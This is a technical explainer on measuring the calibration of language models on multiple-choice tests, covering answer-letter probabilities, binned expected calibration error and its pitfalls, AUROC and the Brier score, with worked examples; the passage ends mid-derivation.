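# Expected calibration error on multiple-choice questions, and whether answer-letter probabilities reveal overconfident guessing

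## Reading a model's confidence from its answer letters

Expected calibration error (ECE) measures the gap between how confident a model is in its predictions and how often they are correct. Researchers often apply it to large language models, and multiple-choice questions make this simple because the model computes a probability for each letter it could answer with. A researcher can treat the largest of these probabilities as the model's confidence, then check whether answers given with 80% confidence, for example, are right about 80% of the time, and whether guesses get low probabilities.

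*Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) includes this sample question in high-school mathematics: "How many numbers are in the list 25, 26, ..., 100?" The options are (A) 75, (B) 76, (C) 22 and (D) 23. The right answer is B, since the list includes both 25 and 100. Subtracting 25 from 100 without adding 1 gives A. The prompt, or the text given to the model, contains the question and the lettered options and ends with the word "Answer:".

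### From logits to a probability for each letter

A language model handles text as tokens, which are short chunks such as a common word, a piece of a rarer word or a single letter. For every token in its vocabulary the model computes a number, the token's logit, and a higher logit marks a likelier next token. Logits can be negative and do not add up to anything in particular, so they are not yet probabilities. The softmax function converts them: it raises the constant e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and divides each result by the sum of all the results. Over the four letters alone, with $z_k$ for the logit of letter $k$, the formula is

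$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{e^{z_A} + e^{z_B} + e^{z_C} + e^{z_D}}$$

Suppose that after "Answer:" the logits of the four letters are 5, 4, 3 and 2. (These are invented numbers, chosen to keep the arithmetic short.)

| Letter | Option | Logit | e to the power of the logit | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 75 | 5 | 148.41 | 0.644 |
| B | 76 | 4 | 54.60 | 0.237 |
| C | 22 | 3 | 20.09 | 0.087 |
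| D | 23 | 2 | 7.39 | 0.032 |

The fourth column sums to 230.49, and dividing 148.41 by that sum gives A a probability of 0.644. Each one-point difference in logit multiplies the probability by e, so A is about 2.7 times as probable as B. Only the differences between the logits matter, so logits of 105, 104, 103 and 102 would give the same four probabilities.

The option-token probability is the probability that a model gives to an answer label, such as "B", as its next token. The softmax runs over the whole vocabulary, so some of the probability goes to tokens that are not answer letters, such as a line break or the first word of an explanation. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) points out that the probabilities of the options therefore sum to at most one. If a tenth of the probability went to other tokens in the example, the letters would have about 0.58, 0.21, 0.08 and 0.03. Dividing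 each by their sum of 0.90 gives the figures in the table. *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (2026) describes a set-up that normalises over the labels in this way, but there are other ways to read the letter, and the choice affects the resulting confidence.

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, use a question about the first president of the United States to illustrate one reason for reading a model's confidence from an answer letter instead of a written-out answer. "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president" are the same answer, but a model that has not seen the options must divide its probability among all such wordings, so no single wording carries the answer's full probability. When the model sees lettered options, each answer corresponds to a single token.

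The top-option confidence for a question is the largest of its option-token probabilities. In the example, the model's answer is A, with a top-option confidence of 0.644. On a four-option question, the four probabilities sum to one, so this confidence ranges from 0.25, when all four are equal, to 1. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) define confidence the same way for neural network classifiers in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, where the prediction is the class with the highest probability and the confidence is that probability.

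### Calibration is a property of many answers

Answer A is wrong, but one wrong answer cannot establish that the model's confidence of 0.644 was too high. If the model gives a hundred answers at this confidence and 64 of them are right, the confidence was accurate, and the mistake about the list is one of the 36 expected errors.

Calibration is this agreement between confidence and frequency. Guo and colleagues illustrate it with 100 predictions, each at a confidence of 0.8, of which 80 should be right. In symbols, with $\hat{Y}$ for the predicted answer, $Y$ for the true one and $\hat{P}$ for the confidence, perfect calibration means

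$$P(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ between 0 and 1}$$

Calibration means that among all the answers given with confidence $p$, a share $p$ is right. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) credits the idea to work by Dawid from 1982, and people who issue probability forecasts, such as for rain, had long been checking them this way. *Stable reliability diagrams for probabilistic classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan, 2021) describes the check as a look back over a series of past forecasts. If a forecaster announces an 80% chance of rain and the day stays dry, that doesn't demonstrate an error, but it does if they announce it on fifty days and only twenty are wet.

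Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, call calibration a "population-level property" and separate it from accuracy. Their example is a model that always has a confidence of 0.7 and is right 70% of the time. The model is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. Good calibration therefore does not guarantee that confidence can be used to identify guesses.

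A model is overconfident when its confidence is higher than its accuracy, the share of its answers that are right, and underconfident when its confidence is lower. The usual way to show both is a reliability diagram. To draw one, a researcher sorts the model's answers into bins by confidence, such as 0.8 to 0.9, and plots each bin as a point, with its average confidence on the horizontal axis and its accuracy on the vertical. A perfectly calibrated model has all its points on the diagonal, where confidence equals accuracy. If a bin holds 200 answers with an average confidence of 0.85 and 130 of them are right, its accuracy is 0.65 and its point falls well below the diagonal, on the overconfident side.

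The diagram does not show how many answers each bin holds, as Guo and colleagues mention. A point far from the diagonal may represent half the test or only a few questions. ECE weights the bins by size when it reduces the diagram to one number.

### What a test score leaves open

The question about the list illustrates the format of MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), which Hendrycks and colleagues introduced in 2020. It is one of the most widely used tests for language models and has 15,908 questions in 57 subjects, including law, history, physics and nutrition, at levels from elementary school to professional examinations. Students collected the questions from freely available sources, including practice questions for the US medical licensing examination. Every question has four options, so blind guessing scores 25% on average. The prompt names the subject and may show up to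 five solved examples before the question. Hendrycks and colleagues then read the probabilities of the tokens A, B, C and D and take the letter with the highest probability as the model's answer, so a model cannot leave a question blank.

A score on a multiple-choice test may be part knowledge and part luck. Suppose a test-taker knows 60 answers out of 100 and guesses blindly among four options on the other 40. Ten of the guesses should be right, for a score of 70%. Another test-taker knows only 40 answers but can rule out two options on each of the other 60 questions. Guessing on those should yield 30 more right answers, and the score is again 70%. Accuracy does not show how many of the right answers were lucky, or which ones.

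Here, a guess is an answer chosen without knowledge that favours it over the remaining options. This definition includes guesses by the second test-taker, who knows something about every question but still has to guess at the end. Kanzow, Schmidt and Kanzow (2023), in *Scoring Single-Response Multiple-Choice Items*, a review of how examiners mark such tests, expect this informed guessing to be more common than blind guessing. Recognition here means choosing an option because the model identifies it as correct, rather than because it is the best of those shown. Kanzow and colleagues use the word for picking out the right option among those printed, which a student may do without being able to produce it from memory. They count this as a weakness of the format.

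Examiners have tried for decades to tell knowledge from luck. One method is certainty-based marking, in which students indicate how sure they are of each answer, often on a three-step scale. *The Reliability and Medical Students' Appreciation of Certainty-Based Marking* describes a scheme in which answers marked as highly certain gain the most marks if right and lose the most if wrong, while answers marked as uncertain gain few marks if right and lose none if wrong. Another method is to ask the same question repeatedly. *Improving Score Reliability of Multiple Choice Benchmarks with Consistency Evaluation* (2025) puts the chance of guessing correctly ten times in a row, with five options each time, at about one in ten million. Repetition exposes blind guessing but requires many runs per question. It is less effective against a model that leans towards the same option each time a question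 is repeated for no good reason, since some of those options will happen to be right.

The option-token probabilities seem to offer an easier way to measure confidence. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note that token probabilities are the only sign of confidence that a language model has by construction, whereas a confidence in words exists only if someone asks for it. Guessing should also be visible in these probabilities. If a model has no reason to favour any of the four letters, it should give each a probability of 0.25, and such answers should be right about a quarter of the time. Partial knowledge should even out the probabilities of only some of the options. For example, one MMLU question asks which vessel a surgeon damaged while removing a thyroid gland, and offers three branches of arteries and one tributary of a vein. Someone who knew only that the damaged vessel must be an artery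 could do no better than give each of the three branches a probability of one third.

An overconfident guess would show as a high probability on a letter that is often wrong. For example, logits of 5, 1, 1 and 1 give the first letter a probability of 0.948 and each of the others 0.017. A model that recognizes the right answer can produce the same probabilities, so a single question can't distinguish recognition from guessing, but accuracy over many questions can. At this level of confidence, a calibrated model is right about 95% of the time. If a model is right closer to 50% of the time, many of its confident answers were guesses.

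Even then, some of these answers may not be guesses. A model that puts 0.948 on 75 in the question about the list may have subtracted without adding one. A reliability diagram counts that methodical mistake the same way it counts a random guess. High probabilities on correct answers are open to doubt as well. Kadavath and colleagues observe that good calibration on such questions requires a model only to weigh the options against one another, not to judge whether any of them is correct on its own. A softmax over four letters sums to one even if all four options are false.

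Developers build a language model in two stages, pretraining and post-training. Pretraining produces a base model, which has learned to predict the next token. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, describe the base model as having learned the distribution of language in a large body of text. Post-training then teaches the base model to follow instructions or earn reward, for instance from human ratings. Chatbots use the resulting post-trained models.

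There is some reason to expect a base model's letter probabilities to be roughly calibrated. The usual training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next, and Guo and colleagues recall the standard result that this loss is lowest, in expectation, exactly when the predicted probabilities equal the true ones. If the letters that follow "Answer:" in the training text are mostly correct, a model that predicts the text well should also give roughly calibrated probabilities to the answers. This argument is weaker for questions unlike anything in that text. *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (2026) objects that the model is trained to predict the next token, not to estimate whether a completed answer is correct. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* extends the objection to post-training on human preferences, which also does not require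 the probability of an answer to match how often that answer is right.

Developers could settle much of this by publishing calibration figures for their own models, but they seldom do. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the public reports on nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration results, though they acknowledge that they may have missed isolated cases. The exception they name is OpenAI's older technical report on GPT-4.

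## The binning formula for expected calibration error, with a worked example

A reliability diagram shows the gap between confidence and accuracy in each bin. Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average of these gaps, weighted by the number of answers in each bin. Later papers usually credit the formula to Pakdaman Naeini, Cooper and Hauskrecht (2015), in *Obtaining Well Calibrated Probabilities Using Bayesian Binning*. They proposed a recalibration method, which adjusts a classifier's probabilities after training to bring them closer to the observed frequencies, and used ECE as one of five measures to test it.

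### The original definition

The calculation starts by sorting the predictions on the test data and dividing them into $K$ bins. Pakdaman Naeini and colleagues used ten. They then define ECE and a companion measure, the maximum calibration error (MCE):

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{i=1}^{K} P(i)\cdot|o_i - e_i| \qquad\qquad \mathrm{MCE} = \max_{i=1,\dots,K}|o_i - e_i|$$

$P(i)$ is the fraction of all predictions in bin $i$, $o_i$ is the true fraction of positive cases in that bin, and $e_i$ is the mean recalibrated probability there. The absolute value counts every gap as error, whether the probabilities are too high or too low. MCE is the largest gap in any bin, however few predictions the bin holds.

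The definition refers to positive cases because the task was binary. The predicted probability was always that of the positive class, so 0.05 meant near certainty that the case was negative, rather than low confidence. That prediction was well calibrated if about 5% of the cases given that probability turned out positive.

One of their tests used simulated data in two classes that no straight line could separate, with 1,000 cases for training and 1,000 for testing. A linear support vector machine, which can only draw a straight boundary, had an ECE of 0.28 and an MCE of 0.52. Their recalibration method reduced these to 0.03 and 0.09. A support vector machine with a curved boundary classified 99% of the cases correctly, but its probabilities were still poorly calibrated, with an ECE of 0.14 before recalibration.

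Their method averages over many ways of dividing the predictions into bins, because any single division may have the wrong bin width. But the ECE they used to judge it relies on a single division into ten bins. Nixon, Dusenberry and colleagues (2019) point out in *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning* that the definition of ECE also leaves open how to place the bins and how to handle more than two classes.

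### The version for the chosen answer

Guo and colleagues settled both points. They replaced the probability of the positive class with the confidence in the predicted class, and the fraction of positive cases with the fraction of predictions that are right. Any number of classes then reduces to a single yes-or-no outcome, which is whether the chosen answer was correct. For $n$ answers in $M$ bins, their formula is

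$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

where $B_m$ is the set of answers in bin $m$, $|B_m|$ is their number, $\mathrm{acc}(B_m)$ is the share of them that are right and $\mathrm{conf}(B_m)$ is their average confidence. The bins have equal width, and Guo and colleagues used 15 of them in their main results. Applied to answer letters, this is the top-option ECE. Only the largest option-token probability for each question enters the calculation, so the question about the list of numbers would contribute its 0.644 and nothing about the other three letters.

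Suppose a model has answered 20 questions, and its confidences fall into three groups.

| Bin | Answers | Mean confidence | Right | Accuracy | Gap | Share of answers | Share × gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 8 | 0.95 | 6 | 0.750 | 0.200 | 0.40 | 0.0800 |
| Middle | 7 | 0.65 | 4 | 0.571 | 0.079 | 0.35 | 0.0275 |
| Low | 5 | 0.35 | 2 | 0.400 | 0.050 | 0.25 | 0.0125 |

The last column sums to 0.12, which is the ECE, and the largest gap is 0.20, which is the MCE. The model is overconfident in the high and middle bins and slightly underconfident in the low one.

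Counting answers gives the same number more quickly. The confidences in each bin add up to the number of questions a calibrated model would be expected to get right, which is 7.6 in the high bin, 4.55 in the middle and 1.75 in the low. The model actually got 6, 4 and 2 right, so the bins are off by 1.6, 0.55 and 0.25 answers. These gaps total 2.4 answers, and dividing by the 20 questions gives an expected calibration error of 0.12.

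MCE is much less stable than ECE because a handful of answers can decide it. Guo and colleagues applied the method of Pakdaman Naeini and colleagues to a network that sorts small photographs into ten classes. Afterwards, the ECE was 0.54% but the MCE was 72.64%. The bin with the 72.64% gap must have held fewer than 80 of the 10,000 test images, because a larger bin would have pushed the ECE above 0.54% by itself. Guo and colleagues warn that MCE seems very sensitive to the binning and is less suited to small test sets.

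### A lower bound from two averages

In the example, the mean confidence over all 20 answers is 0.695 and the accuracy is 0.60. The model is overconfident by 0.095 overall, which is less than its ECE of 0.12. ECE is never smaller than the absolute difference between mean confidence and accuracy.

The proof takes two steps. The mean confidence over all answers is the average of the bins' mean confidences, weighted by bin size, and the same holds for accuracy. The overall difference is therefore the weighted sum of the gaps with their signs left on:

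$$\overline{\mathrm{conf}} - \overline{\mathrm{acc}} = \sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{n}\bigl(\mathrm{conf}(B_m)-\mathrm{acc}(B_m)\bigr)$$

The absolute value of a sum is at most the sum of the absolute values, which here is the ECE. Hence

$$\bigl|\overline{\mathrm{conf}} - \overline{\mathrm{acc}}\bigr| \le \mathrm{ECE}$$

The two sides are equal unless some bins are overconfident and others are underconfident. In the example, the signed sum is 0.0800 + 0.0275 − 0.0125 = 0.095, which is less than the sum of the absolute values, 0.12, only because the low bin is underconfident.

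This gives a quick check on published figures. If a paper reports a mean confidence of 90%, an accuracy of 70% and a top-option ECE of 0.12, the three figures cannot all come from the same answers, because the ECE would have to be at least 0.20. Perhaps the paper calculated the ECE after recalibrating the probabilities and the mean confidence before. A program that uses each bin's midpoint instead of its mean confidence can also give an ECE below the minimum, by up to half a bin's width. *ConfidenceBench* (2026), a test of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, defines the signed difference alongside the ECE, which makes the check easy.

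A model whose mean confidence equals its accuracy may still have a large ECE if it is overconfident on some questions and underconfident on others.

### Top option or all options

The formula can also use the probabilities of all the letters. *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (Kumar, Liang and Ma, 2019) gives the example of a patient with a 50% chance of a benign tumour, a 10% chance of an aggressive cancer and a 40% chance of some other condition. The 10% matters a great deal to the patient, but a measure based only on the top prediction ignores it. Nixon and colleagues add that ignoring the lower probabilities is a more serious problem when the labels are noisy, because second and third choices are then right more often.

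To compute the all-option ECE, a researcher treats each option as a separate prediction. A question with four options supplies four probabilities, each with an outcome of 1 if that option is correct and 0 if not. The binning and averaging are the same as before.

The two versions can give very different numbers for the same model. Suppose a model guesses on every question, with a probability of 0.90 on one letter and 0.033 on each of the others, and is right 25% of the time. Its top-option ECE is 0.90 − 0.25 = 0.65. For the all-option ECE, a quarter of the probabilities are 0.90 and have that same gap of 0.65. The other three quarters are 0.033, while the options they belong to are correct 25% of the time, a gap of 0.217. The result is

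$$\tfrac{1}{4}\times 0.65 + \tfrac{3}{4}\times 0.217 = 0.325$$

This is exactly half the top-option figure, and the ratio falls as options are added. With ten options and an accuracy of 10%, the same 0.90 probability on one letter gives a top-option ECE of 0.80 and an all-option ECE of 0.16. A model that is extremely overconfident in its chosen answers can therefore have an all-option ECE that looks moderate.

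The lower bound isn't useful for the all-option version. When a question's four probabilities sum to one, they average 0.25. Exactly one option in four is correct, so the overall difference between the average probability and the fraction of correct options is zero for every model.

Pooling can hide errors in the top-option version too. Suppose a model always has a confidence of 0.70 and is right on 50% of the questions it answers with A and 90% of those it answers with D. If the two groups are equally large, their errors cancel and the ECE is zero. Nixon and colleagues recommend computing the error for each class separately and then averaging. In their results for an image classifier with 1,000 classes, recalibration by binning cut the ordinary ECE from 0.067 to 0.015, but the class-by-class version fell only from 0.224 to 0.181.

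### Cancellation within bins and noise between them

Errors can also cancel within a single bin. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) gives an example in which a model predicts probabilities of 1/4 and 3/4 equally often, but the events happen half the time in either case. Every prediction is off by 1/4, so the true calibration error is 1/4. But if all the predictions go into one bin, the average prediction and the observed frequency are both 1/2, so the ECE is zero.

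Merging bins can therefore lower the ECE but never raise it. In the worked example, merging the middle and low bins reduces it from 0.12 to 0.095, because the underconfidence in one offsets part of the overconfidence in the other. Kumar and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data, the binned error never exceeds the true calibration error. They also construct cases where the binned error is zero but the true error is at least 0.49.

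They tested how much this matters on an image classifier with 64.3% accuracy. After recalibrating it, they measured its error on 25,000 images with different numbers of equal-count bins. The error seemed to be about 0.02 with 15 bins, but it was at least twice that with more bins. They used a root-mean-square version of the error and report that the finding also holds for ECE. But smaller bins are noisier, and noise also raises the measured error.

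The noise comes from the limited number of answers in each bin. Even if a model is perfectly calibrated, the share of right answers in a bin will differ a little from the average confidence by chance. The formula adds up the absolute values of these differences, so positive and negative ones do not cancel.

The size of the effect follows from the binomial distribution. In a bin of $m$ answers, each with a true chance of 0.5 of being right, the accuracy has a standard deviation of $0.5/\sqrt{m}$. For a roughly normal variable, the mean absolute deviation is $\sqrt{2/\pi}$, or about 0.8, times the standard deviation. The expected gap is therefore about $0.4/\sqrt{m}$. With ten equal-count bins, $m$ is a tenth of the number of questions $n$, which gives

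$$\text{expected ECE of a perfectly calibrated model} \approx 0.4\sqrt{\frac{10}{n}}$$

| Questions | Answers per bin | Expected ECE from chance alone |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | about 0.13 |
| 1,000 | 100 | about 0.04 |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | about 0.013 |

These are averages over many repetitions of the test, for confidences near 0.5, where chance has the largest effect. At a confidence of 0.9, they are roughly 40% lower. MMLU's 57 subjects average about 280 questions each, so a perfectly calibrated model could show an ECE of up to about 0.08 on a typical subject.

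The worked example is far too small to support any conclusion. With only 20 answers, a calibrated model whose answers in the three bins had true chances of 0.95, 0.65 and 0.35 of being right would have an expected ECE of 0.12, the same as the supposedly miscalibrated model.

Binning thus has two opposite effects on the result. *Evaluating and Recalibrating Probabilistic Classifiers from One-Bit Threshold Queries* (2026) gives a formula for its own estimator with a separate term for each effect. Noise from the finite sample raises the expected result, and cancellation within bins lowers it. More data reduces the noise, but it reduces the cancellation only if the bins also become narrower.

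Kumar and colleagues study a correction for the noise that comes from meteorology. It uses squared gaps, and from each bin's squared gap it subtracts an estimate of what chance would contribute:

$$\bigl(\mathrm{conf}(B_m)-\mathrm{acc}(B_m)\bigr)^2 - \frac{\mathrm{acc}(B_m)\,\bigl(1-\mathrm{acc}(B_m)\bigr)}{|B_m|-1}$$

In the worked example, the weighted squared gaps sum to 0.019 and the corrections to 0.040, so the corrected estimate is −0.021. A negative value means the gaps are no larger than chance would explain. Kumar and colleagues prove that the number of answers needed for an accurate estimate grows with the square root of the number of bins with this correction, and with the number of bins without it.

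### Choosing the bins

Equal-width bins suit four-option questions poorly. The top-option confidence cannot fall below 0.25 when the four probabilities sum to one, so the bins from 0 to 0.1 and from 0.1 to 0.2 are always empty. Most of a strong model's answers may fall in the last bin. Nixon and colleagues found that, for this reason, one or two bins typically contribute most of the ECE.

Equal-count bins each hold the same number of answers, so their edges depend on the data. *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (2026) uses them for four-option questions and sets the number of bins by Sturges' rule, which takes the base-2 logarithm of the number of questions, adds 1 and rounds up. For 1,000 questions this gives 11 bins. *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* (2026) uses another rule, adding bins as long as accuracy rises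 from each bin to the next. A drop in accuracy at higher confidence is more likely to be noise than a real feature of the model, so it suggests that the bins have become too small.

Nixon and colleagues compared the two kinds of bins by ranking several recalibration methods with 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 bins. A rank correlation of 1 would mean that the number of bins did not affect the ranking. The average correlation was 0.59 for equal-count bins and 0.37 for equal-width bins. Rankings were more consistent with equal-count bins, but with either kind, changing the number of bins could change which method looked best.

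| Convention | Example of its use | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal-width bins | Guo and colleagues, 15 bins | The edges are the same for every model | Some bins are empty and others crowded |
| Equal-count bins | *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning*, 11 bins | Every bin has enough answers to estimate accuracy | The edges differ between models, and a bin may span a wide range |
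| Fewer bins | Pakdaman Naeini and colleagues, 10 bins | Less noise | More cancellation within bins |
| More bins | Nixon and colleagues, up to 50 bins | Less cancellation | More noise |
| Top option only | Guo and colleagues | Measures confidence in the answer given | Ignores the other options |
| All options | Nixon and colleagues, class by class | Covers every probability | Can make overconfidence in the chosen answer look small |

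In recent work on language models, the number of bins has often mattered less than these rankings suggest. *Beyond the Final Layer* (2025) recomputed the ECE of two models on a multilingual version of MMLU, using 10 to 25 bins. For languages other than English, the ECE stayed between 22.8% and 23.3% for one model and between 26.8% and 28.3% for the other. Errors this large are easy to detect with any reasonable binning. *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026) reports that the ECE of the same confidences rose from 0.133 with 5 equal-width bins to 0.156 with 20. Some of that rise was bound to happen, because the 20 bins are the original 5 cut into quarters, and cutting bins can't lower the ECE. The paper compared three sets of confidences, and their ranking did not change.

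The number of bins affects ECE more when confidences cluster on a few values. *Rescaling confidence* (2026) asked GPT-5.2 to state its confidence on MMLU questions as a number from 0 to 100, and most of the answers were round numbers such as 90, 95 and 100. Because so many answers were at or near the edge of a bin, the ECE differed by up to about 13% of its value between 10 and 20 bins. A difference of a few percent between two models means little in such cases. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense complain that papers rarely justify their choice of bins.

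### Estimating the error without bins

No method can estimate the squared version of ECE accurately for every possible model and data set, however many answers are available. Chatterjee and Barber (2026) restate a proof of this in *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration*. Accuracy might jump up and down between confidences extremely close together, and no sample would contain enough answers at each confidence to reveal this. Estimating it therefore requires assuming that accuracy changes fairly smoothly with confidence.

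Their own estimator sorts the answers by confidence. For each answer and its neighbour, it subtracts the confidence from the outcome (1 or 0) and multiplies the two differences, then averages these products over the whole list. Consider two neighbours with a confidence of 0.8. The product is 0.04 if both are right, −0.16 if only one is, and 0.64 if both are wrong. If the true accuracy is 0.8, the products average to zero, because each difference averages to zero and the two are independent. If the true accuracy is 0.5, they average to 0.09, the square of the 0.3 gap between confidence and accuracy. Chatterjee and Barber prove that the estimator's expected value never exceeds the true squared error and comes close to it when accuracy varies smoothly.

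Berta, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *V-ECE*, estimate the unsquared calibration error by splitting the data. They use four fifths of the answers to fit a model of how accuracy depends on confidence. For each answer in the remaining fifth, they count confidence minus outcome if the model indicates overconfidence, and outcome minus confidence if it indicates underconfidence. They repeat this for each fifth and average the results. Binned ECE also uses a direction for each gap, but that direction is determined from the same answers used to measure the gap, so chance variation always counts as error. With separate answers, chance variation cancels out on average, and a wrong guess about the direction can only lower the expected estimate.

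The method also divides the error into overconfidence and underconfidence. In the worked example, simple binning would give 0.1075 for overconfidence and 0.0125 for underconfidence. Their sum is the ECE of 0.12, and their difference is the overall gap of 0.095.

To test the estimators, Berta and colleagues took the predictions of 176 two-class classifiers and generated new outcomes from known probabilities, so they knew the true calibration error. Most estimators that fit and measure on the same data overestimated the error in 69 to 98% of trials, compared with 13 to 34% for variants of the team's own method. But the ordinary formula with 15 equal-count bins estimated the unsquared error about as accurately as the team's default estimator, while the equal-width version was significantly worse. The classifiers used tabular data and were mostly well calibrated, with a median true error of 0.012,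 so the ranking may differ for language models with much larger errors.

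## What calibration says about guessing, shown with five imaginary test-takers

We don't know which answers a real model guessed, so it is hard to check whether its confidence reveals them. With imaginary test-takers, we can decide which answers are guesses. Each of the five below answers 100 four-option questions and gives a confidence for each answer.

- Anna knows nothing. She guesses on every question with a confidence of 0.25 and gets 25 right.
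- Ben also knows nothing and gets 25 right, but his confidence is always 0.90.
- Clara knows the material for 60 questions. She answers those with a confidence of 0.95 and gets 57 right. She guesses on the other 40 with a confidence of 0.25 and gets 10 right.
- David gives the same answers as Clara, but his confidence is 0.95 throughout.
- Emma gives the same answers too, with a confidence of 0.67 throughout.

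The guessers get exactly as many questions right as chance predicts, so luck doesn't affect the comparison. A real guesser in Anna's place could easily get 21 or 29 right.

| Test-taker | Accuracy | Top-option ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 0.25 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.188 |
| Ben | 0.25 | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.610 |
| Clara | 0.67 | 0 | 0.88 | 0.104 |
| David | 0.67 | 0.28 | 0.50 | 0.300 |
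| Emma | 0.67 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.221 |

AUROC measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, with 0.5 meaning no separation. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome, so lower is better. Both scores here use only the confidence in the chosen answer.

### What a high error reveals

Anna and Ben guess equally often, but Anna has an ECE of zero and Ben has an ECE of 0.65. ECE therefore measures only confidence that the results do not support, not guessing.

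David's confidence implies 95 right answers, but he gets 67. The shortfall of 28 comes entirely from his guesses. He gets the expected 57 right on the 60 questions he knows, but only 10 of the expected 38 on the 40 he guesses. A large ECE can therefore reveal overconfident guessing in the test as a whole, provided that confidence is higher than accuracy. This needs checking because someone who got every question right with a confidence of 0.72 would have the same ECE as David, 0.28.

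The error alone is not enough to work out how many times David guessed. If his guesses are blind, each one adds 0.95 − 0.25 = 0.70 to the total, and 28 divided by 0.70 gives the correct number, 40. But if he could always rule out two options before guessing, each guess would add only 0.95 − 0.50 = 0.45, and it would take about 62 guesses to produce the same error. Someone who saw only David's confidences and results could not tell which had happened.

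### What a low error can hide

Clara and Emma both have an ECE of zero, but only Clara's confidence helps find mistakes. A teacher who checked the 40 answers Clara gave with a confidence of 0.25 would find 30 of her 33 mistakes. Emma's confidence doesn't show which answers to check first, so a teacher who checked 40 of them at random would find about 13 mistakes.

Emma gives her overall accuracy as her confidence on every question. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note that anyone can push ECE towards zero this way. In *Calibration of Probabilities*, a review of research on human confidence, Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips (1976) worried that people in training might learn to answer every question with the overall proportion of correct statements, which would produce "excellent calibration but no information".

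Recalibration can have the same effect. If a researcher replaces David's 0.95 with his observed accuracy of 0.67, his results look the same as Emma's. His ECE falls from 0.28 to zero, but his guesses are as hard to identify as before.

### AUROC

AUROC stands for the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. To draw the curve, a researcher moves a threshold through all possible confidences. At each threshold, the curve shows the share of right answers above it against the share of wrong answers above it. The area under the curve equals the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half:

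$$\mathrm{AUROC} = P(\hat{P}_{\text{right}} > \hat{P}_{\text{wrong}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,P(\hat{P}_{\text{right}} = \hat{P}_{\text{wrong}})$$

Clara has 67 right answers and 33 wrong ones, which makes 67 × 33 = 2,211 pairs.

| Right answer's confidence | Wrong answer's confidence | Pairs | Counts as |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.25 | 57 × 30 = 1,710 | 1 |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 57 × 3 = 171 | ½ |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 10 × 30 = 300 | ½ |
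| 0.25 | 0.95 | 10 × 3 = 30 | 0 |

The total is 1,945.5, and dividing it by 2,211 gives an AUROC of 0.88. For the other four test-takers, every pair is a tie, so each has an AUROC of 0.5.

AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences. *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness* (Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh, 2024) gives the example of a model whose confidence is 0.9 whenever it is right and 0.8 whenever it is wrong. The model is clearly miscalibrated, but its confidence separates right answers from wrong ones perfectly. Similarly, if Clara raised her 0.95 to 0.99 and her 0.25 to 0.90, her ECE would rise from zero to 0.28, the same as David's. She would be overconfident when guessing, but her AUROC would still be 0.88 because her guesses would still have lower confidence than her other answers.

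Plaut and colleagues found that real models can resemble this overconfident version of Clara. They tested 14 chat models on five multiple-choice tests, and most were clearly overconfident. Average AUROC ranged from 0.52 for Falcon 7B, the least accurate model, to 0.86 for GPT-4 Turbo, the most accurate. Across models, AUROC rose with accuracy (a correlation of 0.83), but calibration error had no significant correlation with accuracy (−0.21). Fourteen models are too few to rule out a moderate link between accuracy and calibration, and all of them are now old. Still, the results show that a model's confidence can be badly inflated but still higher, on average, when the model is right.

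Test-takers who guess cannot get a perfect AUROC, even if their confidence shows which answers are guesses. Of the two test-takers described earlier who both score 70%, one knows 60 answers and guesses blindly on 40, and the other knows 40 and guesses between two options on 60. If both give a confidence of 1 to the answers they know, and the first gives 0.25 to guesses and the second 0.50, both have an ECE of zero, but their AUROCs are 0.93 and 0.79. Lucky guesses lower AUROC because they are right answers with low confidence, and the first test-taker has 10 of them while the second has 30. AUROC measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, which is slightly different from separating known answers from guesses.

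### The Brier score and its three parts

The Brier score dates from 1950 and comes from weather forecasting. For $n$ answers with confidences $\hat{p}_i$ and outcomes $y_i$, coded 1 if right and 0 if wrong, it is

$$\mathrm{BS} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(\hat{p}_i - y_i)^2$$

An answer with a confidence of 0.95 adds 0.0025 to the sum if it is right and 0.9025 if it is wrong.

The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means that test-takers get the best expected score by giving their true chance of being right. Suppose that chance is $p$ and the confidence is $q$. The expected score is then

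$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = (q-p)^2 + p(1-p)$$

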